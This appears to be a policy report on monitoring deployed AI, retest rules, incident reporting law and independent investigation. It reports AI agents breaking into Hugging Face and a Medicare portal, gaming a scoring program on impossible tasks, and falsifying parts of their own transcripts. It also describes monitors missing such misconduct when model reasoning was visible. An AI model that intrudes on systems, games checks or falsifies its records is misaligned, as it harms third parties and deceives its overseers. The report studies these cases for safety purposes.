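The deadlines apply to decisions, so opening the alert doesn't meet them. The analyst doesn't need permission to pause more agents than the table requires. Only Farah or Kim may restart them after an alert of the third kind, and whoever does so has to write down why the agents behaved as they did and what will prevent a repeat. It makes sense for more people to be allowed to stop an agent than to restart it, because a mistaken pause is usually easier to undo than a break-in.

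Analysts also need to know that they won't get into trouble for a reasonable false alarm. Otherwise they have the same reason to stay silent as the evaluators in the volunteer's dilemma, because people would see the delay from stopping the system the next morning but not the accident it might have prevented.

These defaults could still do harm. Suppose a hospital uses Heron to move appointments between computer systems. A pause halfway through could leave patients with no appointment in either system. The developer should test beforehand whether each customer's work can stop safely, and give customers a way to continue by hand. For some customers, it may be better to block Heron from changing anything but let it finish reading and reporting. Farah can stop Heron but can't tell from the logs which patients are waiting, so she also needs to know whom to call at the hospital.

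## Linking tests before release with monitoring after it

Novak's analysts can only respond to what the monitors look for, and the test reports are a good guide to what they should look for. For each risk the testers studied, the developer can choose a sign of it to watch for in real use, a threshold for acting and an owner. Surprises in use should also be reported to the testers, who should either write a new test or reconsider an old conclusion.

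For Heron, the list might begin like this (the findings are again invented):

| Result before release | What the monitor looks for | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron changed files outside the chosen folder until Ito's repair | Changes outside the folder without the user's approval | One | Novak |
| Heron found flaws in old network software | Scans of machines that don't belong to the customer | One | Novak |
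| The filters missed 3 of 200 questions about growing pathogens | Similar questions, including reworded ones | Two from one account in a week | Brandt |
| Heron never mixed up two customers' data | One customer's dummy records in another's answers | One | Novak |

The last row is there because a test that finds nothing may have missed something.

Real use can also make a test result more precise. Ito's repair passed all 120 tasks, which left a possible failure rate of up to about 2.5%. If 3,000 customer sessions contain planted instructions and Heron never obeys one, the upper limit falls to about 0.1%. But Novak has to know how many sessions contained such an instruction, since 3,000 ordinary sessions without an accident would show very little. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that information about exposure and failures may be unrecoverable if nobody collects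 it from the start, so Novak needs to set up this count before launch.

### One finding through a full cycle

Suppose a customer complains on 12 May that Heron has overwritten a year of invoices. Novak's monitor raised no alert, because an employee had approved the change. The logs show that Heron asks each user for permission about 40 times a day, and that users approve 97% of the requests, usually within two seconds.

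The finding was closed in March on the assumption that users would read the requests. Ito reopens it, and Farah blocks all changes outside the chosen folder. Marsh's laboratory writes a new test in which 60 office workers use Heron for a day and each get one harmful request among the routine ones. With the old design, 44 of them approve it. Ito's engineers then change Heron so that it asks once per job, names the files it would overwrite and keeps copies for 30 days. In a second group of 60, only 7 approve the harmful request. Chen and the risk executive accept the remaining risk because customers can now restore their files, and Farah lifts the block. Novak starts monitoring what share of requests each customer approves within two seconds, and will tell Ito if any customer's share is more than half in any week.

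The old test and the old monitor both missed the problem because they checked whether Heron asked its question but not whether anyone read it. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, gives a school example of broader monitoring, which covers staff training and how much students trust the AI. The results inform new test scenarios and measures. Developers also need information that doesn't depend on their tests, such as complaints.

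### Three bugs that users noticed first

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three overlapping bugs in the software and servers that run Claude gave some users worse answers in August and early September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
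| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code, from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| New code exposed a hidden compiler fault | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Wrong choices of the next piece of text by Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |

Users began to complain in early August, when the first bug affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic shared requests among its servers made the bug much worse, and complaints jumped that day. Anthropic had already opened an investigation because complaints kept coming, but it didn't immediately connect the jump to the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong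 servers. Anthropic made its first repair on 2 September, four weeks after the first bug appeared.

Anthropic's usual checks, including benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, didn't show the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. In a rough calculation, a model that normally gets 75% of questions right, but only 55% on the wrong servers, loses 0.16 percentage points on average if 0.8% of requests are misrouted. An evaluation would need nearly 600,000 questions per version for that drop to be twice the usual random error. If 16% of requests were misrouted, about 1,500 questions would be enough. Both figures assume that test questions reach the servers by the same route as customers' requests.

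Some users could notice the fault more easily because a person whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one misrouted message. A monitor that compared servers, or flagged users with a run of bad answers, might have detected the fault sooner than one that averaged over all users.

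Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers had trouble finding examples to study. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so customers' conflicting reports could all be accurate. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

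The compiler fault had been present for months, but a workaround from December 2024 had hidden it. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Nobody knew the workaround was also hiding this fault, so a note beside it couldn't have warned them. More testing without the workaround might have caught the fault, though it appeared only with certain models and server settings, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

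Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. Plotting complaints against a dated list of changes would also help. It would have given the engineers who changed the routing on 29 August a reason to check their own work first.

### When a change calls for a retest

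These bugs affected the quality of answers, but a change of server could just as easily bypass a safety filter. Heron's developer therefore needs rules for changes like this as well as for new weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

| Change | Retest when | What to repeat | Who announces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Always | The full set of tests | The head of training |
| Standing instructions | The wording on safety, permissions or tools changes | Tests on that subject | The product manager who edits them |
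| Tools | Heron can reach or change something new | Tests of user limits and network break-ins | The engineer who adds the tool |
| Safeguards | Someone loosens, replaces or removes one | The attacks it was meant to stop | The head of safeguards |
| Serving infrastructure | Hardware, routing or compression changes | A fixed set of questions on every platform, sent the way customers send them | The operations manager |
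| Users | A new kind of customer signs up, or an untested use passes 5% of sessions | Tests built around that use | The sales manager, or Novak if the logs show it |

Each announcement goes to Reyes before the change takes effect, or within an hour for emergency repairs. Reyes then searches the old reports for results that the change invalidates. Marsh's finding about deleted files is easy to check because it lists the changes that would invalidate it. The owner of each affected risk decides whether the change can go ahead before the retest.

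Small changes can fall below these thresholds and still add up, as they did in the GPT-4o update. A full retest every three months would catch some of that. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, raise the harder problem that agents may choose their own tools while they work. No engineer has added these tools, so nobody announces them. For Heron, the monitor should alert Reyes whenever an unfamiliar tool appears in the logs.

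### What Anthropic's audits had missed

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the break-ins during its cyber tests and admitted that its pre-release auditing hadn't warned of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had seen milder forms and described some of them in its system cards. One model had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business simulation, and another had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic calls one of the underlying problems *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions. Until it investigated the break-ins, Anthropic hadn't tracked biased reasoning closely or measured it across training runs.

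A monitor for the mild form might not have helped. Looking back, Anthropic found mild biased reasoning in 2.0% of Mythos 5's late training episodes and 2.5% of those of its successor, Mythos 5.1. Yet Mythos 5 did much worse than Mythos 5.1 in the new tests for severe cases. A developer should therefore check that a warning sign predicts the danger before relying on it.

The assessment also led Anthropic to reconsider a decision about training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra tasks that taught the model to respect boundaries. Anthropic released the version without these tasks because employees found it much more usable. That version had done slightly worse in alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a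 version trained with a wider set of these tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5 (lower is better). A small drop in a safety score may well be noise, which is a reason to run more tests before choosing the more popular version.

Anthropic's new pre-release tests include a hacking exercise whose only solution is out of scope. It had never before tested an exercise that combined this with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. To study the problem, it also built:

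- **Coding tasks that a model can't finish without crossing a boundary.** Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. But the older Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70%, so this test could have given a warning months earlier if it had existed.
- **A simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.** None of the eight production models that Anthropic tested carried it out, but a model deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.
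- **Twelve scenarios that tempt a model into biased reasoning.** Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 had the lowest scores.

Anthropic is cautious about what these tests predict. In the hacking exercise, models took severely harmful actions only after correctly concluding that something about the situation was fake. Anthropic plans to add tests with thousands of steps and with several agents.

Anthropic also replayed three of the incidents through its monitors. One monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included the model's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic hid that reasoning.

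### Who can see what after release

Anthropic could investigate these incidents because it had complete transcripts. Once a model is on sale, several organisations usually hold parts of the record.

| Party | Usually holds | Is well placed to notice | Can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests, answers and safeguard alerts from its own service | The same problem at many customers | Change the model or suspend an account |
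| Cloud host | Traffic, billing and server faults | A fault on one type of machine | Reroute traffic or cut off a customer |
| Application builder | Its own prompts, tool logs and complaints | What an agent did inside the product | Switch off a feature |
| User | The task and its outcome | Whether the answer did harm | Stop using it and report the problem |

Neumann and Singh give an example in which an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis, another model writes a reply, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. Each supplier might look at its own part and find nothing wrong. The employee could say it was only a stressful day, but may not know which company to tell.

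Patterns are also hard to see from one customer's records. Suppose a fault affects one Heron session in 1,000. A customer with 300 sessions a month has a 74% chance of seeing no cases in a given month, and may dismiss a single case as bad luck. The developer could see about 150 cases a month across 500 such customers. But if the customers use Heron through a cloud host that doesn't share its logs, the developer may see none.

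*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides monitoring data into three categories: how people integrate and use the model, how they use each application, and what harm results. Developers often have the first, but customers are more likely to have the other two. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a similar division, in which developers track changes in a system's behaviour and hospitals check its safety in clinical work. It notes that separate data stores may limit monitoring across organisations.

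Companies can share a lot without sharing conversations. A hospital could send Heron's developer weekly counts of sessions, permission requests, approvals and restored files. If a count looks odd, the developer could ask for a particular transcript, with names removed and a deletion date set. Even counts can reveal confidential information if they describe only one customer, so the contract should set a minimum group size for sharing them.

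Users can also report problems. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose collecting these reports over time and using them to evaluate a system. This could connect cases that no single company sees together. But people who report problems aren't a random sample, and one popular post can produce hundreds of similar complaints, so the reports are better for finding a fault than for estimating how common it is.

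There are few established practices to copy. In a report on the challenges of monitoring deployed AI, based on three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for more guidance.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that releases a model's weights may not see any of the model's use. A company that runs gpt-oss on its own machines doesn't have to send OpenAI any logs. It can also change the model, its instructions or its safeguards without telling anyone, so the rules for retesting Heron wouldn't work for such a model. Outsiders can examine the weights, but Neumann and Singh point out that the software around an open model can remain hidden.

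Cloud companies that host the model can see part of its use through their traffic data, and the developer could agree with them before release on which counts they will share. The developer could also publish an address for reports and regularly test the most popular modified versions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* discusses hidden patterns in a model's output that would help investigators trace it. This method still has to be made compatible with privacy, and someone who can alter the model may be able to remove the pattern.

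If an unexpected problem appears after people have downloaded a model, the developer can still add a new test, warn the public and make the next version safer, but can't recall the version already released. It therefore makes sense to offer the model as a hosted service for a few months first, so the developer can monitor it and switch it off if necessary. This would reveal only some of the problems, because hosted customers may use the model differently from people who download it.

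### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes monitoring after release a legal duty for providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applications or act as safety components in lifts. Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, which may come from the organisations that use the system, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must include a written monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation.

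It is not entirely clear when the monitoring duty in Article 72 starts to apply. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the requirements for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. But the postponement doesn't cover Article 72, which is in a part of the Act that has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore lists the monitoring duty as already in force for AI in many regulated products.

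The duty probably has little practical effect yet, because the requirements that providers would check against don't apply yet. Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems that go on sale before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The design-change trigger seems narrower than the rules for Heron, because a new kind of user doesn't change a system's design.

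The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, in September 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. That is three months before the first deadline, so a company that waits for the template may have little time to start collecting the right data. The EU's optional Code of Practice already requires monitoring of general-purpose models after release.

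The Act will also require some handoffs between companies. If a customer turns Heron into a system for sorting job applications, the customer can become the provider and take on the monitoring duty. Heron's developer must then tell the customer about known limitations and failure modes and provide access for testing, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The information should include Marsh's findings. But the developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn Heron into a high-risk system. A customer who does so anyway may have to monitor the system without knowing what the testers found.

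## Reporting and investigating incidents that involve several organisations

An incident can involve organisations that never agreed to have anything to do with an AI system. Suppose that Heron, during a test at Marsh's laboratory, gets out and enters a hospital's booking system. The hospital isn't a customer and may never have heard of Heron. The developer could plan its calls like this:

| Who needs to know | What they need first | Who tells them | When |
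|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | What Heron did, when, and which passwords to change | Farah | Immediately |
| The laboratory | Which run it was, so that staff can stop similar runs and keep the logs | Farah | Immediately |
| The laboratory's other clients | The faulty setting and the dates | Marsh | Within one working day |
| Other developers whose agents might do the same | The weakness, without confidential details | Ito | Within a week |
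| Authorities | The known facts, and what is still unclear | Chen | By the shortest legal deadline |

Farah doesn't need a full account before phoning the hospital. Farah only needs to say that an agent entered the booking system on Tuesday, that nobody yet knows what it copied, and which number to ring. If Marsh discovers the break-in first and can't reach Farah within an hour, Marsh should make the call, even if the hospital might then hear twice. That is much better than the hospital not hearing at all, which could happen if the laboratory and the developer each leave the call to the other.

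Putting these duties in the contract helps. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and on what each supplier must do. But the hospital has no contract with anyone in the table, and if it notices the intrusion first, it may not know whose agent was responsible, as happened to Hugging Face. Every developer therefore also needs an address where outsiders can report an attack and someone who will search the company's logs.

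### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government learned of it in September. Much of the timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes these documents.

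| Date in Australia | What happened | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | OpenAI or Services Australia, if either had noticed |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | Both |
| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the email | Services Australia |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | Both agencies |
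| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the incident | The government |
| 24 September | The public learns of it | |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get unpublished data from another health agency, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal, where it read public and non-public files. The information included overall health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

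OpenAI discovered the break-in during a review of billions of past runs, which it had begun after the attack on Hugging Face. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August and counts 84 days between the break-in and the notice. For the first 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, but it knew for the remaining 30.

The 54 days were a failure of monitoring that Services Australia shares, since its own systems hadn't detected the intrusion either. The 30 days are harder to excuse, even though a review of that size probably produced many leads to check and OpenAI may have wanted to be sure. The weakness in the portal was still there for anyone else to find, and only OpenAI could warn the agency about it.

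OpenAI then sent its warning to an inbox for members of the public to report security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability", explained what the model had done and offered a briefing. Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. An intrusion that has already happened shouldn't wait a day or two, as a flaw that someone has merely noticed can, and a phone call to the security centre would have made clear which this was. OpenAI also had access to more senior people. Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, though it isn't clear whether Altman knew about the break-in by then.

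Like OpenAI's on-call responders in June, the agency's staff investigated competently but told too few people. It is sensible to check a tip before alarming the prime minister's office, because a public inbox presumably gets many mistaken ones. But this tip came from a large AI developer reporting its own model, and sending the national coordinator a short note on 11 September would have taken almost no effort. The news reached the coordinator eight days later.

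Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and ordered a review by government agencies. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October. Kwon also said OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting system for such incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

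On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government plans a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", and will consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps against harm by one's own AI model. None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review only asks officials to consider a reporting duty with a time limit, and sets no start date. The government hasn't released the full review, so outsiders can't tell what it concluded about the nine days in September.

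### What existing laws require

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require some AI developers to report incidents, or soon will. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, and following the EU's Code of Practice is one way to meet that duty. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover the most capable models.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
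|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or certain kinds of deception by a model | Much the same as in California |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
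| Who reports | The developer, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | The developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Internal tests | Covered if they lead to a serious incident | Covered if they meet the trigger, except for deception that a test was meant to provoke | Much the same as in California |
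| Outside evaluators | No duty of their own | No duty, but any member of the public may report | No duty of their own |
| In force | The duty since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The deadlines differ widely, but none starts until the developer knows about the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought the Medicare notice forward from 10 September to about 14 August, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI looked through its records. A deadline could also discourage a company from looking, so the duty to report works best alongside a duty to monitor.

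The conditions that trigger a report matter more. Most of the American ones require an injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt in the Medicare or Hugging Face incidents. California officials said that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

The California officials' view could be disputed, because SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The outside investigators at OpenAI later found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The officials may still be right, since the falsifications were small and the agents were trying to fool a scoring program. But a developer that finds such a case needs to know within days whether the law applies,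 and the law's wording makes that hard to determine.

A lower threshold would soon give officials more reports than they could read if companies had to report every case separately. Australia's reviewers suggest a duty that covers misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. That could include any case where an agent does something its developer didn't intend, and METR had already documented 44 such incidents in its pilot study of four developers. A more useful rule would require a prompt report whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission, however small the damage, and a regular summary of cases that stay inside the company. Under that rule, the Medicare incident would have been reportable on the day OpenAI found it.

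The rules also leave out the evaluator. In late July, Irregular was apparently the only organisation that knew which four developers' models had broken out of its tests. It warned the developers, but neither the Code nor SB 53 required it to tell a government. The authorities might have received four separate reports without anyone noticing that the incidents had the same cause. An evaluator that finds one fault affecting several clients should therefore have its own duty to report it. All three sets of rules also require developers to report to officials but not to the organisation whose system the agent entered, although a privacy law or a contract might require that.

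American federal policy is less settled. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice visa form had found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete applications to the State Department. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. As of 30 November companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

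### Warning people about a flaw before anyone uses it

Software companies have a well-established way to handle flaws that haven't yet caused harm, called *coordinated disclosure*. The person who discovers a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between discoverers and makers, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. The deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report, and the secrecy protects users until the flaw is published.

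This is harder when several companies have the same flaw, because the first to announce a repair alerts attackers to the flaw in everyone else's products. A coordinator contacts all of them and agrees on a date for announcing it together. In June 2017 researchers told chip makers about two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that affected most modern processors. The companies planned a joint announcement for 9 January 2018, but outsiders worked out so much from early repairs that the companies had to announce six days sooner. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't informed the government's computer emergency team beforehand. A flaw is harder to keep secret when more organisations need to know about it, and someone important may still first hear of it from the news.

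AI flaws often affect several companies because a jailbreak written for one model may work on others. Longpre and colleagues proposed three changes in 2025:

- Researchers would file standard reports that name the affected systems and versions, explain how to reproduce the flaw and say who could be harmed.
- Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules for good-faith research.
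- A shared coordination centre would pass each report to everyone who may need to act, including other developers and the companies that build products on their models.

Researchers would report to the centre, which would resolve Nicholas Carlini's question about whom to tell. Suppose a researcher finds that planted instructions make Heron delete files and that the same trick works on two other agents. At present the researcher has to find a contact at each of the three developers, and would probably miss a fourth developer whose agent nobody tried. With a centre, the researcher would file one report, and the centre's staff would ask all the developers to run the same check.

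A fixed deadline for repairs suits AI models less well than ordinary software. A software company can often correct a few lines of code, but a developer that retrains a model to resist one attack may find that a slightly different version of the attack still works, as Ito did with Heron. The centre might have to publish a warning and a temporary precaution after 90 days, and keep the working attack secret for longer. It would then hold working attacks on many companies' models, which would make it a very attractive target for thieves.

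### What developers tell one another

Large developers already have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, which announced in March 2025 that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to misuse a model, and worrying new capabilities. A private agreement makes sense because competitors would otherwise hesitate to describe their weaknesses to one another, and some of the details would help attackers.

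It is hard to judge how well the channel works, because members keep what they share confidential. The published accounts of the break-ins during Irregular's tests describe warnings from Irregular to its clients and don't mention the Forum. Evaluators, hospitals and developers outside the Forum can't rely on the channel. Members also decide for themselves what to share, and may hold back when an incident is embarrassing or likely to end in court.

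The Forum could answer some of these doubts without revealing any secrets. Each year it could publish how many warnings members sent, how soon after discovery they sent them, and how many warnings led another member to find the same problem. If twenty warnings had led to six such discoveries, the agreement would clearly be worth having. If members had sent only one warning in a year with as many break-ins as 2026, they would need to explain why.

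### Three investigators inside OpenAI

A company can describe its own incident honestly and still leave out what its staff didn't think to look for. A week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to establish what the agents did and why, whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. The investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

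OpenAI agreed to a narrower outside investigation, limited by terms it set. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research arrived on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, for six days in all.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, though the team concentrated on 7 to 13 July |
| Questions | Seven, about the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation |
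| Out of scope | Earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs |
| Payment | None, apart from roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the research |
| Publication | The team could describe its scope and terms in general; OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, whereas early accounts held that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was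 outside their task.

This changes what OpenAI needs to fix. Hiding the answers better would have done little about agents that were trying to understand the scoring. Removing impossible tasks addresses one reason the agents started doing this. For the same reason, someone at Marsh's laboratory solves each task before Heron gets it.

The investigators also found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Transcripts are usually the main evidence of what an agent did, so in any later investigation it is useful to check them against records the agent can't change, such as network logs on a separate machine.

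Much remained unclear to the team. Some of the agents' messages and activity were missing from its data. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They don't know why so many of the attacking agents stopped early on 12 July. They didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of one agent. If they had gone home after the planned two days, they would probably have published that mistake.

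The biggest gap is that the team didn't examine how OpenAI's staff had responded. It also didn't check OpenAI's own report, which it hadn't seen before publication. Only OpenAI has therefore investigated what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, whom they told, and who approved the restart on 7 July. The team also couldn't look for causes in earlier training incidents, although agents had first built a message board during training. By METR's own standard, the investigation covered the behaviour fairly well but the root cause only partly.

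OpenAI's right to remove material seems to have done limited damage. The published report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. But OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and the team paraphrased others. The team also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. Readers can't compare the two versions, so they have to trust the investigators' judgement about what mattered.

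Gathering the transcripts for METR's review of Anthropic's break-ins brought the missed fourth incident to light before METR had reached any conclusion. This is the review's only documented result. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where the investigators complained in their second private report that the data was incomplete and received a fuller set on the next visit. When outsiders ask for all the records, the company has to put them together, and that alone can expose a gap.

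### Should a company be able to say no?

OpenAI chose whether to invite investigators, and it set the dates and subjects. An airline has no such choice after a crash, because international civil aviation rules require a state to investigate an accident on its territory and give the investigators unrestricted access to the wreckage and flight recorders. In the United States, the manufacturer and the airline usually help gather facts, but the National Transportation Safety Board writes the analysis without them.

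GovAI argues that the current system doesn't reliably ensure that serious AI incidents are reported, independently investigated or used to make the rest of the industry safer. Even the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also lists mandatory incident reporting and independent verification among the gaps in regulation.

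The investigators at OpenAI supplied some of the best evidence for giving investigators compulsory powers. They acknowledge that their judgement calls about drafting and redaction were influenced by the concern that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders. They stand by their conclusions, and their openness about this pressure is a reason to trust them. Still, investigators would not face this pressure if companies could not refuse them.

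Voluntary access also has advantages. The team was at work eight days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement and published its report four weeks later, whereas a full air-accident investigation often takes a year or more. OpenAI gave the team more data than planned, and its staff answered questions while the company was still conducting its own investigation. People may be less forthcoming with an official who can compel them to talk. A new government agency would also struggle to hire people who can interpret a thousand transcripts of a model that no one outside the company has used, and its work in the first years might be worse than METR and Redwood's.

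Aviation addresses people's fear of talking to investigators by separating safety from blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, and American law keeps the safety board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. AI developers have no such protection, and California is suing OpenAI partly over the Hugging Face attack. Australia may offer some protection from penalties to companies that report promptly, but it is also considering the new criminal offence. Engineers who think their answers could lead to a prosecution will want a lawyer before they explain what happened.

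The two approaches can work in sequence. The company could invite outsiders within days to establish the basic facts, as OpenAI did. If an agent had entered someone else's system, a public investigator would take over, with the right to set the period, interview staff and examine training records. The company could ask for redactions, but the investigator would make the final decision. Developers would have to keep the exact model and its logs from the first day, because a retrained version may not reproduce the incident. The Medicare case would probably have needed only a short investigation, but it could have let someone outside OpenAI find out what the company was doing in the 30 days before it sent its email.

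## Ways to join up oversight, and how to test them

Investigators can explain how a warning got lost, but only after the damage is done. Developers and governments can also act beforehand by changing who is responsible for connecting the separate parts of oversight. A well-documented case in aviation shows what can happen when nobody has that responsibility.

### What nobody saw whole on the 737 MAX

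Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft, and it asked experts from NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine the approval process with some of its own staff. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, came out in October 2019.

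The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Information about MCAS was scattered across many documents, which went to groups that had little contact with one another. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development without updating all the documents. The FAA's staff knew MCAS existed, but the reviewers found that the documents the staff received contained no evaluation of it as a complete function. The reviewers believed the staff would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had known in detail what it did.

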